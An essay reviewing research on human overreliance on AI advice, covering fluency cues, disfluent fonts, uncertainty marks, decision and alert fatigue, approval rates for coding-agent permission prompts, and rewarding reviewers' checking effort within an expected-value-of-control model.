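Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, wrote short summaries about silk, matcha and quantum computing. Some were true and others contained inventions, such as a fictional Chinese dynasty, but the researchers tried to keep the same scholarly style throughout. Eighty-one non-experts on the topics each rated three summaries from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Some summaries had a label disclosing that AI had written them, and others had a panel showing how many of their claims had support.

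| | Fabricated | True |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 6.28 | 5.78 |
| AI label | 5.04 | 6.70 |
| Evidence panel | 3.93 | 8.08 |

When people saw only the text, they rated the fabricated summaries no lower than the true ones. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that people rely on fluency, and some participants did say they had judged by how well the text read. But the experiment had no clumsily written versions, so it can't show that fluency raised the ratings. People who know little about silk might be just as unable to spot a falsehood in clumsy prose. The topics also differed, since the only true summary shown without a label or panel was about quantum computing and the fabricated ones were about silk and matcha.

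There is also some evidence against a simple fluency effect. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026), 306 people judged English texts that had supposedly been machine-translated into Chinese and back. Next to the original, they saw either a version simplified by ChatGPT or that same version with some of the lost content restored by a researcher. For simple stories, people rated the more faithful version 0.58 points higher on a seven-point scale. For passages from Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*, the difference was only 0.02 points.

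The simplified version never did better, as it should have if people had judged mainly by ease of reading. But the researchers asked people to compare each version with the original, and a fluent AI answer might not prompt that check. They also tested the two versions in separate periods, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), AI systems repeatedly rewrote a cautious text and an assertive text about artificial sweeteners. Readers found both more credible after rewriting. The assertive text's average rating rose from 3.65 to 4.41 on a seven-point scale. But the rewriting also made cautious language more assertive, so the results don't isolate the effect of fluency. A better test would present the same claims in smooth or clumsy prose, with the same length and stated confidence, and record whether people check them.

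### What polish used to indicate

Judging reports by their polish can be sensible if careful authors are more likely to produce polished work. Suppose that 10% of reports contain an error, and that authors polish 90% of the sound reports but only 30% of the faulty ones. Then 3.6% of polished reports are faulty. If AI makes every report equally polished, 10% of polished reports are faulty. With the earlier values for the checking model, a reader who still believes the figure is 3.6% catches 30% of the errors instead of 75%, and lets through 7 faulty reports per hundred instead of 2.5.

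Galdin and Silbert (2025) found a similar change in job applications in *Making Talk Cheap*, a study of proposals for coding work on Freelancer.com. Before language models were common, workers put more effort into proposals that were closely tailored to a job, and tailoring predicted whether they would complete it. An increase of one standard deviation in tailoring improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as asking for $26 less. After language models became common, tailoring no longer predicted completion. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, the more tailored ones tended to take less effort.

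Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52% after the tool arrived, with a larger fall among experienced employers. Employers adapted by giving more weight to workers' past records. Tailoring isn't the same as ease of reading, but the result suggests that people can learn to discount a cue once it takes little effort to produce. Employers may have found this easier than a doctor would, because the average job attracted about 51 bids and they could see many well-tailored proposals side by side, whereas a doctor reads one draft at a time.

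Fluency might still help someone choose between AI systems, if the systems that write badly also make more mistakes. It is much less useful for identifying which answers are wrong when they all come from one system that writes well. A garbled sentence may still be a reason to check an answer, but fluent writing is hardly a reason to skip the check.

### Making text harder to read

If easy reading discourages thought, people might think more carefully when text is hard to read. Alter and colleagues reported such an effect in 2007, using three maths problems with tempting wrong answers. In one, five machines take five minutes to make five widgets, and the reader must work out how long 100 machines would take to make 100. The tempting answer is 100 minutes, but the right answer is five. Of the 40 Princeton students tested, those given a hard-to-read font solved 2.45 problems on average, compared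 with 1.90 for those given a normal font.

Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, combined the original experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, none of which found a significant benefit from the hard-to-read font. Across all 7,367 people, the average score was 1.43 with the normal font and 1.42 with the hard-to-read one. The original improvement came entirely from the widgets problem, which only 4 of 20 students had solved in the normal font. Half of another sample of 300 Princeton students solved it, so the original normal-font group had probably done unusually badly by chance.

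Supporters of the idea suggested that only more able people benefit, since others can't solve the problems however long they think. Meyer and colleagues tested this on 2,145 people who could solve all three problems once they knew that the tempting answers were wrong. Before getting that hint, they scored 2.46 with the normal font and 2.45 with the hard-to-read one. Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2020), in *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems*, also found no benefit, regardless of people's skill with numbers.

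Hard-to-read fonts slowed people down slightly, from about 50 seconds to 53 in the four experiments that measured time. But in experiments by Thompson and colleagues, they didn't make people less confident in their answers. People may have spent the extra seconds making out the words. Meyer and colleagues thought slower reading might still help memory, but *Disfluent Difficulties Are Not Desirable Difficulties*, by Taylor, Sanson and colleagues, reports no memory benefit from Sans Forgetica, a font designed to improve memory.

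None of these experiments involved AI advice, but EVC theory gives little reason to expect a better result with it. A hard-to-read font affects right and wrong answers equally, so it doesn't help the user estimate p. If it also makes checking more tiring, it raises the effort cost c, and the user should check less.

### Marks that show where to look

A visible mark of uncertainty can also interrupt easy reading, but a good one appears more often on wrong recommendations. Suppose that 10 of 100 recommendations are wrong, and a system marks 20 as doubtful, including 8 of the wrong ones. With the earlier values, the best response is to check the marked recommendations thoroughly and accept the rest. This lets through 2.5 errors, the same as checking all 100 equally, but takes 60% less effort. Marks placed at random would be no more help than the font in deciding which recommendations to check.

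Steyvers and colleagues found that people were least confident in an answer when its explanation said "I am not sure", and most confident when it said "I am sure". When the researchers looked only at ratings where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, people's confidence was closer to the models' accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most of them lacked specialist knowledge, and when they chose a different answer from the AI system's, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI system was right 39% of the time on the same questions. A mark can correct someone's estimate of p without making them better at finding the right answer. It may still be useful if it leads them to consult a source or an expert.

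Outside the laboratory, a chatbot's expressions of doubt seem to make only a small difference to whether users check what it says. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation from a chatbot. When the chatbot had expressed uncertainty, the odds that the user asked for evidence or confirmation, rather than carrying on, were about 10% higher. The chatbot may have expressed doubt mostly on questions where users would have asked anyway, and the records don't show whether anyone checked the answer elsewhere.

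Reliable marks are also hard to produce. The evidence panel that worked so well for Zhang and colleagues was always right because they had set it by hand. They also built an automatic version that searched the web for support and compared several answers to the same question. They tested it on 200 AI answers, 41 of which a language model had judged false. The automatic score was higher for a true answer than for a false one only about 54% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Web searches can find support for a popular misconception, and comparing answers can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

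A cue that makes people more wary of AI answers may not change how much they rely on them. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that showed the evidence for each claim in AI answers about research papers. The interface lowered trust among 26 users, but they relied on the answers about as much as before. A sample this small could easily miss a modest change.

The source people consult when they doubt an answer also matters. In an experiment for *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people were much worse at judging wrong AI answers when they had supporting information from a language model than when they had the source document. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a chatbot's answers and recorded how 77 people used those answers. Some of those who relied on the chatbot most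 hesitated over its answers, but they asked the same chatbot about them and then accepted what it had told them.

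## Decision fatigue and alert fatigue in professional review

A warning that AI advice is uncertain helps only while reviewers still respond to it. A radiologist near the end of a long shift may ignore the warning because thinking now takes more effort. A colleague may ignore the same warning first thing in the morning because the last fifty like it were false alarms. The first is decision fatigue and the second is alert fatigue, and they have different causes in the checking model.

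*Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2025) describes decision fatigue as a tendency to make less effortful decisions as the mental burden of earlier ones builds up. In the model, decision fatigue is a rise in the effort cost c. Alert fatigue is a learned response to warnings that mostly do not matter. For a warning, p is the chance that it points to a real problem, and L is the loss from ignoring it when it does. False alarms lower the reviewer's estimate of p, and accurate warnings about trivial problems lower their estimate of L.

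Suppose two reviewers start with the earlier illustrative values (p = 0.10, L = 10, k = 1 and c = 0.25) and apply 1.39 units of effort to each warning. One then gets tired enough for c to double, while the other sees so many false alarms that their estimate of p halves.

| | Tired reviewer | Reviewer used to false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Best effort now | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| After a rest that returns c to 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.69 |
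| After learning that warnings are now twice as likely to be right | 1.39 | 1.39 |

The two reviewers behave the same way, but rest should restore checking only in the tired one. More precise warnings should help both, since even the tired reviewer then has more to gain from looking. So if a hospital makes its alerts more precise and responses improve, it hasn't shown that alert fatigue was the problem.

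Decision fatigue probably also affects more of a reviewer's work than alert fatigue does. A tired reviewer will probably check everything less, including drafts that carry no warning. A reviewer who has learned to ignore one kind of warning will probably still read other things carefully, and keep ignoring that kind of warning even after a holiday.

Rest breaks and better warnings can fail for unrelated reasons. Work piles up during a break, and the longer queue could cancel the benefit of the rest. Reviewers who dismiss warnings unread won't discover that the warnings have improved, so a researcher would have to tell them.

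### Parole hearings before and after a meal

The best-known evidence for decision fatigue comes from Israeli parole boards. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings that eight judges made over 50 days. The judges heard 14 to 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, and stopped for a morning snack and for lunch. They ruled in the prisoner's favour about 65% of the time at the start of a session and almost never by the end. The rate returned to about 65% after each meal.

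Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated decisions wear judges down and make them more likely to leave things as they are. Refusing a prisoner's request did seem to take less work. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average, compared with 5.2 for unfavourable ones, and their written verdicts were nearly twice as long.

Critics doubted that the order of cases was arbitrary. *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (Glöckner, 2016) recounts that Weinshall-Margel and Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings, including a judge, and concluded that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in a session. Those prisoners are also less likely to get parole. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline in favorable rulings remained after they accounted for legal representation.

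Glöckner objected to the size of the effect. A fall from 65% to 5% equals a difference of 1.96 standard deviations, more than twice what researchers conventionally call large. He showed that a judge who never tires could produce a similar pattern. Approvals take longer, so a judge who avoids starting a case that looks long just before a meal will tend to leave likely approvals until afterwards. In his simulation, with five minutes left in a session, the judge could still fit in 12% of the cases that would end in approval and 46% of those that would end in refusal. Approvals would make up about 13% of the cases that fit, compared with 36% of all cases.

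This explanation requires judges to guess roughly how long the next case will take, and Danziger and colleagues maintain that judges knew nothing about the case in advance. When Glöckner removed the guessing from the simulation, the decline shrank to about 15%. Even that decline depended partly on the original analysis leaving out the last 5% of cases in each session.

New data from the same boards suggest a smaller effect. Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, collected 804 rulings from 82 days and kept the cases at the end of each session. Approvals fell from about 60% to about 30%. Having a lawyer didn't explain the decline, and tests of Glöckner's account found little evidence that session planning was the main cause. Two of the researchers also worked on the 2011 study, so this isn't an independent replication. The study also can't separate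 tiredness from hunger or bad mood, since a meal break might relieve all three.

A tired reviewer of AI advice might not err in the same direction as a tired judge. The easier option for the judges was to refuse parole, but a reviewer with a finished draft on the screen usually finds it easier to accept. The checking model predicts only that a tired reviewer will look less closely. Some people cite the parole result as a reason to give judges AI decision aids, which Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, considers a mistake because the result is doubtful.

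A replication also cast doubt on ego depletion, the theory behind the parole study. The theory holds that acts of self-control draw on a limited mental resource, so each act leaves less for the next. Glöckner cites the replication, by Hagger and Chatzisarantis, in which 23 laboratories tested 2,142 people. The depletion effect was 0.04 standard deviations, which was not distinguishable from zero.

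This is strong evidence against a resource that runs low after one short laboratory task, but weaker evidence about the seventh hour of a shift, because real work may be much more tiring. EVC theory doesn't depend on such a resource, because the cost of effort could rise during a shift for other reasons, such as boredom making the alternatives more attractive.

### Nurses at the end of a shift

Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, avoided many of these problems. They studied 231,076 calls to a Swedish telephone service, where 174 nurses rated how urgently each caller needed to see someone on a five-point scale. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis before they had access to the data. Like the checking model, their theory treats fatigue as making thinking more effortful. They predicted that tired nurses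 would gather less information, fall back on the rating they usually gave for that type of complaint, and rate calls as more urgent to be safe.

One comparison used the afternoon hours when two shifts overlap. By then, nurses on the morning shift had worked for 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, while those on the afternoon shift had worked for about half an hour and taken four. Both groups received calls from the same pool in near-random order. The other comparison was between busy runs of calls just before and just after a break of 8 to 40 minutes. These restrictions left 2,779 to 9,648 calls for each main test.

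| | Estimated effect of fatigue | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of giving the usual rating, late in a shift | 7% higher | 6% lower to 20% higher |
| Urgency, late in a shift (standard deviations) | 0.05 higher | 0.00 to 0.10 higher |
| Odds of giving the usual rating, before a break | 9% lower | 23% lower to 6% higher |
| Urgency, before a break (standard deviations) | 0.04 lower | 0.10 lower to 0.02 higher |

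Andersson and colleagues report that the data were at least 22 times more likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted effect. That ratio depends on how large an effect they considered possible beforehand. Their analysis plan allowed for very large effects, which can make data from a small real effect look like evidence of no effect.

The researchers designed the study to detect odds 50% higher or a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, and every interval in the table excludes effects of that size. A small increase in urgency late in a shift is still possible.

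Their data also show how easily someone could find decision fatigue by mistake. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around 8 a.m., 19.3% at around 6 p.m. and 21.1% at around midnight. People who call at midnight probably have different problems from those who call in the morning, which could produce this rise even if the nurses were not getting tired.

The study is less conclusive about checking because it measured what nurses decided but not how carefully they decided it, and it had no independent record of the right answers. A nurse who asked fewer questions might still have given the same rating. Software also guided the nurses through the symptoms, which may have kept their questions thorough when they were tired. A caller on the line probably keeps a nurse engaged too, whereas nobody notices if a doctor only glances at an AI draft.

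Some research still supports an effect of prolonged effort. *Clinical decisions and time since rest break* (2019) looked for a shift towards easier, more cautious referrals in about 4,000 calls to a Scottish helpline, and Andersson and colleagues mention telephone research that found that urgency ratings rose with the time since a nurse's last break. *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* studied bank credit officers, whose cases came from an electronic queue they couldn't influence. Its researchers argue that neither criticism of the parole study applies to theirs.

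Meier and colleagues also cite evidence that people get worse at a single mental task the longer they do it, and that voters become more likely to choose the status quo further down a long ballot. So work can probably tire people enough to change their decisions. Given the Swedish study, though, it would be unwise to assume that c rises much in every profession over an ordinary working day.

### Warnings that rarely matter

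Earlier research found that clinicians override between 49% and 96% of the alerts their software gives them, according to Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. Many of these overrides are justified, but some have led to serious harm, including deaths.

Ancker and colleagues studied why clinicians override so many alerts. They analysed the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York from 2010 to mid-2013. The software showed these clinicians almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and more than 300,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted about 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

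The researchers considered two explanations. Clinicians might have too much information to deal with, some of it useless, or they might become numb to an alert they had seen many times. The table compares how often clinicians above and below the median on each measure accepted reminders.

| | Above the median | Below the median |
|---|---|---|
| Patient visits per year | 21.8% | 20.6% |
| Reminders per visit | 15.8% | 26.7% |
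| Share of reminders that repeated an earlier one | 17.0% | 25.4% |

After adjusting for other factors, the researchers found that the acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit. It was 10% lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats (the same reminder, for the same patient, in the same year). The number of visits made no detectable difference to the acceptance rate.

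The result for repeats fits the idea that clinicians learn which warnings are worth reading, since a repeat rarely contains new information. But ignoring reminders could also cause the repeats, if a reminder comes back until someone acts on it. The result for reminders per visit may not involve learning either, because visit time is limited and each extra reminder leaves less time for the others.

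The study also can't rule out decision fatigue, because visits per year don't measure how long a clinician has been working when an alert appears. A clinician who sees few patients in a year may see them all on two exhausting days a week.

Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians' responses to six newly introduced reminders didn't steadily decline over time, although an earlier study had found that responses to alerts about clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. In the checking model, the estimate of p should fall only if the alert keeps turning out to be unimportant, so a useful one could hold people's attention for years. A new alert might also get a poor response from the start if clinicians judge it by the old ones.

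People with alert fatigue may not feel tired. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a participant whose system gave no effective alerts said "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there". The model predicts this when the estimated payoff is too low to make any checking worthwhile. Someone who dismisses every warning without reading it spends almost no effort, so a questionnaire about tiredness could miss people who have stopped responding to alerts.

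### Alerts from AI systems

An AI system can be fairly accurate and still produce mostly false alarms if the problem it looks for is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 hospital patients have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A system flags 16 of them, along with 98 (10%) of the other 980 patients. Only 16 of its 114 alerts, or 14%, are right. Halving the false alarms would raise this to about 25%.

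The same accuracy would be much less useful to a security team looking for malicious logins. If one login in 1,000 is malicious, fewer than one alert in 100 would be right. With k = 1 and c = 0.25, investigating an alert is then worthwhile only if the loss from missing a real attack exceeds about 31. The loss may well be far greater, but an analyst who has never seen an attack may not act as if it is.

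Reviews of hospital technology suggest that staff respond to false alarms by paying less attention. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* covers 48 studies of alerts from devices worn by patients. Thirty found mainly negative effects, 14 positive and four mixed. Frequent false alarms interrupted staff, who sometimes ignored the alerts or switched them off. These studies concern vital signs, so applying them to warnings about AI-written text is an inference.

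*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes research by Slight and colleagues in UK hospitals, where nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. Comparing nurses by alerts per shift doesn't separate alert fatigue from decision fatigue, because a nurse with more alerts may also have sicker patients and a harder shift. To separate the two, a researcher could vary the share of alerts that are false while keeping their number the same, and test nurses at the start and end of their shifts.

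### What a high approval rate can mean

AI coding agents often ask a developer for permission before actions such as running a test, installing a package or deleting a folder. The company that makes the agent can easily count how often users approve, but a very high approval rate could result from careful review, exhaustion, learned indifference or a sensible decision not to check closely.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of which would do damage. The figures below are again made up.

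| | Careful developer | Inattentive developer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused (of 10) | 9 | 1 |
| Harmless requests refused (of 990) | 11 | 19 |
| Requests approved | 98% | 98% |

The two developers approve the same number of requests, but the inattentive one lets through nine harmful requests instead of one. Approval rates are a poor measure of attention because even a perfect reviewer approves nearly all requests when nearly all are harmless. Override rates for clinical alerts have the same weakness. A doctor who overrides 96% of alerts may be making no mistakes if 96% of the alerts are irrelevant.

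Approving everything unread may be the best choice if the agent works on a disposable copy of the code and the developer can undo whatever it does. The same approval rate would be alarming if the agent could delete a company's customer records. The speed of approval is also an unreliable sign of how much effort the developer put into checking.

A company could learn more by planting a few harmful requests in a setting where approving them does no damage. If a developer refuses most of the planted requests while approving 98% of the rest, the high approval rate is no cause for concern. If the developer refuses fewer planted requests as a session goes on, then more again after a break, fatigue is the likely reason.

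A developer who misses planted requests even when fresh may have learned that the agent's requests are nearly always harmless. The company could then stop the agent from asking about commands that can't do harm, tell the developer about the change, and test again early in the day. If the developer still missed the planted requests, they might not be able to recognise a dangerous command, in which case neither rest nor better warnings would help much.

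Software that learns from people's approvals or overrides faces the same ambiguity. One proposed remedy for alert fatigue is a machine-learning system that suppresses alerts based on each prescriber's past responses. Suppressing a kind of alert saves effort if the doctor dismissed it because it was irrelevant, but if the doctor was tired or had stopped reading, the system would learn to hide warnings that mattered, and the doctor would have even less chance of discovering the mistake.

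## When people value the effort of checking

In the checking model, effort only lowers the value of checking, and a meta-analysis cited by Kukkonen (2025) supports the view that people find mental effort unpleasant. Yet people do crosswords and climb mountains without being paid. In *The Effort Paradox*, Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola (2018) point out that people avoid effort but sometimes value both the effort and what it produces. They acknowledge that their own earlier models, including EVC theory, left this out. If some reviewers value checking itself, they should check more than the model predicts.

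### Valuing the result, the work or the impression it makes

People tend to value what they have worked for. They will pay more for furniture they assembled themselves than for the same furniture assembled by an expert. Most of the evidence concerns the value people assign after the work is done, which can't explain why they did the work. A doctor who traces a mistake through years of records may be proud of finding it, but that pride is a reason to check only if the doctor expects to feel it.

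People may also value effort in itself, as mountaineers say they do, though Inzlicht and colleagues find less evidence for this. They suggest two ways of adding such values to the EVC equation. One increases the value of an outcome in proportion to the effort behind it, so that success feels better and failure feels worse. The other adds a reward for the effort, whether or not the person succeeds. A researcher could distinguish between the two by telling reviewers that nobody will act on their corrections. Reviewers who value only the result should then stop checking, while those who enjoy the work should continue.

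Effort can also impress other people. In eight studies with 5,502 people, Celniker, Gregory and colleagues (2022, *The Moralization of Effort*) found that observers took effort as a sign of moral character and rewarded it with money even when it produced nothing extra. Looking conscientious is different from looking competent, since a specialist who spots an error at a glance shows more skill than a colleague who needs an hour. A reviewer who wants to look conscientious may do only the checking that a manager can see.

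These effects may be weaker with AI advice. According to Inzlicht and colleagues, people are less willing to join an effortful fundraiser when there is an obvious effortless way to support the same cause. A finished AI draft is an obvious effortless alternative to thinking. The benefit of checking also often goes to someone else, such as a patient. *Effort produces after-effects costly for others but valued for self* reports that, after exerting effort, people valued rewards more when they kept them but less when another person received them.

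### Learning to value effort

Robert Eisenberger's theory of learned industriousness proposes that people can learn to like effort. If hard work regularly leads to a reward, the feeling of working hard becomes a sign that a reward is coming, and eventually becomes rewarding itself. *Training Willpower* traces the theory to experiments his team ran on animals and people from the 1970s to the 1990s. Inzlicht and colleagues describe studies in which rats that had to press a lever hard for food later persisted longer in a runway, and students rewarded for demanding mental tasks later worked harder on unrelated ones.

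Clay, Mlynski and colleagues (2022), in *Rewarding cognitive effort increases the intrinsic value of mental labor*, tested the idea on 121 students. For about 15 minutes, the students did the N-back memory test at three levels of difficulty, earning between 1 and 60 cents after each block. In one group, harder blocks paid more, and within each level the researchers paid more when the student's heart responded more strongly, which they took as a measure of effort. The other group got random amounts. Everyone then did 50 addition problems, choosing from five levels of difficulty and knowing they would receive no money or feedback.

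Students whose pay had followed their effort chose an average level of 3.10, compared with 2.87 for the others. The difference was statistically significant after adjusting for how good people thought they were at maths (p = 0.029), but not quite without that adjustment (p = 0.055). In the five online experiments that followed, pay depended only on the difficulty of the block.

| Online experiment | People | Effect on difficulty chosen (standard deviations) | p-value |
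|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 228 | 0.23 | 0.083 |
| 2b | 255 | 0.04 | 0.75 |
| 2c | 241 | 0.29 | 0.026 |
| 2d | 233 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 2e | 500 | 0.29 | 0.001 |

Together, the studies give an effect of 0.22 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.33. At that size, a random person from the rewarded group would choose harder problems than a random person from the other group about 56% of the time. The effect is small but probably real, since it was clear in the largest experiment and the researchers pooled every study they had run online.

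It is less certain that people had learned to value effort. Clay and colleagues can't rule out that they had learned that difficult tasks pay and kept choosing them out of habit. The laboratory experiment doesn't settle this, because its harder blocks also paid more. Choosing a harder problem also doesn't show that anyone enjoyed it, although a follow-up, *The pleasure of effort*, reports that mental challenges can trigger bodily signs of pleasure. The addition problems came straight after the memory test, so the experiments don't show whether the effect would last a week.

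Longer training doesn't guarantee a lasting change, at least for physical effort. *An 8-week jump training did not boost effort value* found no reliable change in how much students valued physical effort, or in how hard they chose to work on a different task. In *Breaking Procrastination Down*, rewarding feedback made effort feel more worthwhile, but people didn't report making more effort. So a reviewer who says that checking has become more satisfying may not be checking any harder.

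Clay and colleagues also explain how people could learn to avoid effort. People fail at hard tasks more often than easy ones, so if only success is rewarded, they come to associate effort with failure. In the earlier example of reviewing AI advice, only one check in 25 found an error. If finding errors is the only reward, the reviewer learns from the other 24 that effort leads to nothing.

### Enjoyment in the checking model

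Let w now stand for the benefit a person gets from each unit of effort, instead of the value of waiting work. Then

EVC(s) = pL(1 − e^(−ks)) − (c − w)s

and the best effort is ln(kpL/(c − w))/k, provided that w is smaller than c and kpL is larger than c − w. The table uses the usual illustrative values, with p = 0.10, L = 10, k = 1 and c = 0.25.

| Benefit per unit of effort (w) | Best effort | Share of errors caught | Recommendations that are wrong and uncaught |
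|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 75% | 2.5% |
| 0.10 | 1.90 | 85% | 1.5% |
| 0.20 | 3.00 | 95% | 0.5% |

Someone who gets 0.10 from each unit of effort will also check recommendations that others would accept without checking. When p is 0.02, they apply 0.29 units of effort, while others apply none.

However, enjoying the effort doesn't lead people to check where it is useful. If w reaches c, the model has no limit on checking, and the user continues until they get bored or run out of time. Even a small w can lead to pointless checks if the first units of effort have almost no cost. With the rising cost used earlier (0.125s²) and w at 0.10, a user puts 0.4 units of effort into checking a recommendation they know is right. This is harmless on a quiet afternoon, but it takes time from patients when they are waiting, and each needless check is another chance to reject good advice.

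People who enjoy thinking may also prefer to ignore the AI system. Suppose that solving a problem alone takes five units of effort and checking an answer takes two. If w is 0.10, enjoyment adds 0.5 to the value of solving and 0.2 to the value of checking. They could be less likely to overrely on AI and still make poor use of it.

The new term makes the theory harder to test, because behaviour depends only on the difference between c and w. A doctor who checks everything may enjoy checking, or may just find it easy. *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice* raises this objection to the effort paradox. Participants strongly preferred the easier of two tasks, but some sometimes chose the harder one, especially when it paid more. How much the harder task slowed participants down predicted whether they chose it.

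Choices that bring no outside reward are more informative. If people only disliked effort, Clay and colleagues' students should all have picked the easiest additions, since nothing depended on the answers. Even the group paid at random averaged close to the middle level. Boredom with very easy sums could explain this, and some students may have wanted to look capable. The researchers tried to keep students from choosing harder sums to look capable by telling them that nobody could see their screens, and excluded seven who didn't believe it.

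### People who like to think

Need for cognition is a lasting tendency to seek out and enjoy demanding thought. *Cognitive effort investment* describes research by Westbrook and colleagues in which people with a higher need for cognition gave up less money to avoid a demanding task. *Need for cognition moderates the relief of avoiding cognitive effort* reports that the relief people get from avoiding effort also depends on this trait. Both findings come from laboratory tasks, so it is an inference that such people also check AI advice more.

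The inference may fail because people don't value every kind of effort equally. Wolff, Stähler and colleagues found that people who valued mental effort were less bored in mathematics, and those who valued physical effort were less bored in sport. Preferences could be even narrower. A doctor may love working out a diagnosis but hate proofreading someone else's, and AI drafts replace some of the diagnosing with proofreading.

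An experiment by Reicherts, Liu and colleagues (2025), *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, gives some evidence about who welcomes effort when using AI. In it, 21 investors managed an imaginary portfolio of funds with two assistants built on GPT-4o. Each person used both, in random order. RecommendAI recommended which funds to buy or sell when they pressed a button. ExtendAI required them to write out their plan and reasons first, then returned their text with comments inserted, usually without recommending particular funds.

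| | RecommendAI | ExtendAI |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on the task | 8.6 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Average workload score | 52.5 | 57.0 |
| Confident in their decisions | 86% | 67% |
| Satisfied after seeing the results | 43% | 67% |
| Would use such an assistant | 86% | 76% |
| Preferred it | 11 people | 10 people |

ExtendAI took twice as long, mostly because of the writing, and almost half the participants still preferred it. Reicherts and colleagues conclude that there are two distinct groups of users, one that wants ready-made recommendations and one that wants to stay involved. They contrast this with earlier studies in which online workers doing simple tasks preferred the AI systems that demanded less thought.

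A sample of 21 people is too small to show how common each preference is. If 10 of 21 choose something, the true share could plausibly be from about 25% to 70%. The researchers also found these participants through mailing lists and personal contacts, because most of the people they first recruited online knew too little about such funds. People who invest their own savings and volunteer for a 90-minute study may well like thinking about investments more than most.

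The participants' reasons also suggest that few of them valued effort for its own sake. Those who liked ExtendAI talked about control and understanding their decisions. One said that anyone who wants to understand has to put in some work, "no pain, no gain", which treats effort as a means to understanding. Others found the writing annoying. One participant found RecommendAI more tiring because he wanted to verify every point it made, whereas ExtendAI's comments built on his own reasoning and needed only a "small check". A person could therefore choose ExtendAI, the slower assistant, to save effort on checking.

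One drawback of writing out a plan was that some participants who had put a lot of thought into theirs admitted holding on to them and treating the comments as noise. This fits the tendency to value what one has worked for. The study had no planted errors, so it can't show whether either assistant made people better at catching bad advice. Diversification, which the researchers used as one sign of a good decision, was slightly better with ExtendAI across countries and slightly worse across sectors, but they didn't test whether these differences were due to chance.

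### Paying for checks or for caught errors

If people can learn to value effort, an organisation might try rewarding reviewers for checking, whether or not they find anything. This would reward the 24 checks in every 25 that otherwise go unrewarded. But the organisation has to see the effort to reward it, and what it can see is easy to fake. A doctor paid for opening the chart can open it without reading it, and one paid for time spent on a draft can just leave it on the screen. Holstein and colleagues' static bonus had the same weakness, because people could earn it by copying the AI system's answer.

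Heart-monitor readings would be harder to fake, but they wouldn't measure how well a reviewer checks a draft. In Clay and colleagues' experiment, a stronger heart response didn't predict better performance on the memory test. A reviewer paid according to these readings could earn the money by working hard but checking the draft ineffectively.

Paying for caught errors rewards the result, but reviewers can game that too. Suppose that 10 of 100 recommendations are wrong and each caught error earns 1. A careful reviewer who catches 75% of them earns 7.5, while one who rejects all 100 unread earns 10. If each correct recommendation rejected were charged 0.2, the second reviewer would lose 8. Reviewers could still report trivial faults as errors, and those who write the AI system's instructions could write them carelessly so that there are more mistakes to catch.

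Another possibility is to pay reviewers for accurately judging how likely each recommendation is to be right. *Monitoring-Based Rewards Enhance Both Learning Performance and Metacognitive Monitoring Accuracy* reports that students benefited from rewards for accurately monitoring their own learning, which suggests that this kind of reward can help. Reviewers could earn the bonus on correct recommendations as well as wrong ones. But they could also earn much of it by giving the system's average accuracy every time, so the bonus would have to depend on how much their estimates improved on that figure.

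A trial could show whether paying reviewers to check AI advice teaches them to value checking. Lin, Westbrook and colleagues (2024) separated rewards for doing well from rewards for choosing difficult tasks. A similar trial with AI advice could pay one group for errors caught, another for checks that an auditor could verify, such as noting which line of the chart supports each claim, and a third a flat fee. The researchers would then stop the bonuses and give everyone a new kind of recommendation, with some errors planted. If the group paid for checks still caught more errors than the flat-fee group, without rejecting more correct advice, the reward would have had a benefit that outlasted the payments. That group might instead check less than the flat-fee group, because rewards can also undermine people's existing interest in a task.

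## Asking for effort only where review pays off

An organisation can design its software to require effort from reviewers instead of paying them to check. Friction is a design feature, such as a countdown or a question the user has to answer, that makes the user spend time or thought before accepting a recommendation. Different kinds of friction change different terms of the checking model, so a design can fail by changing a term that wasn't the problem.

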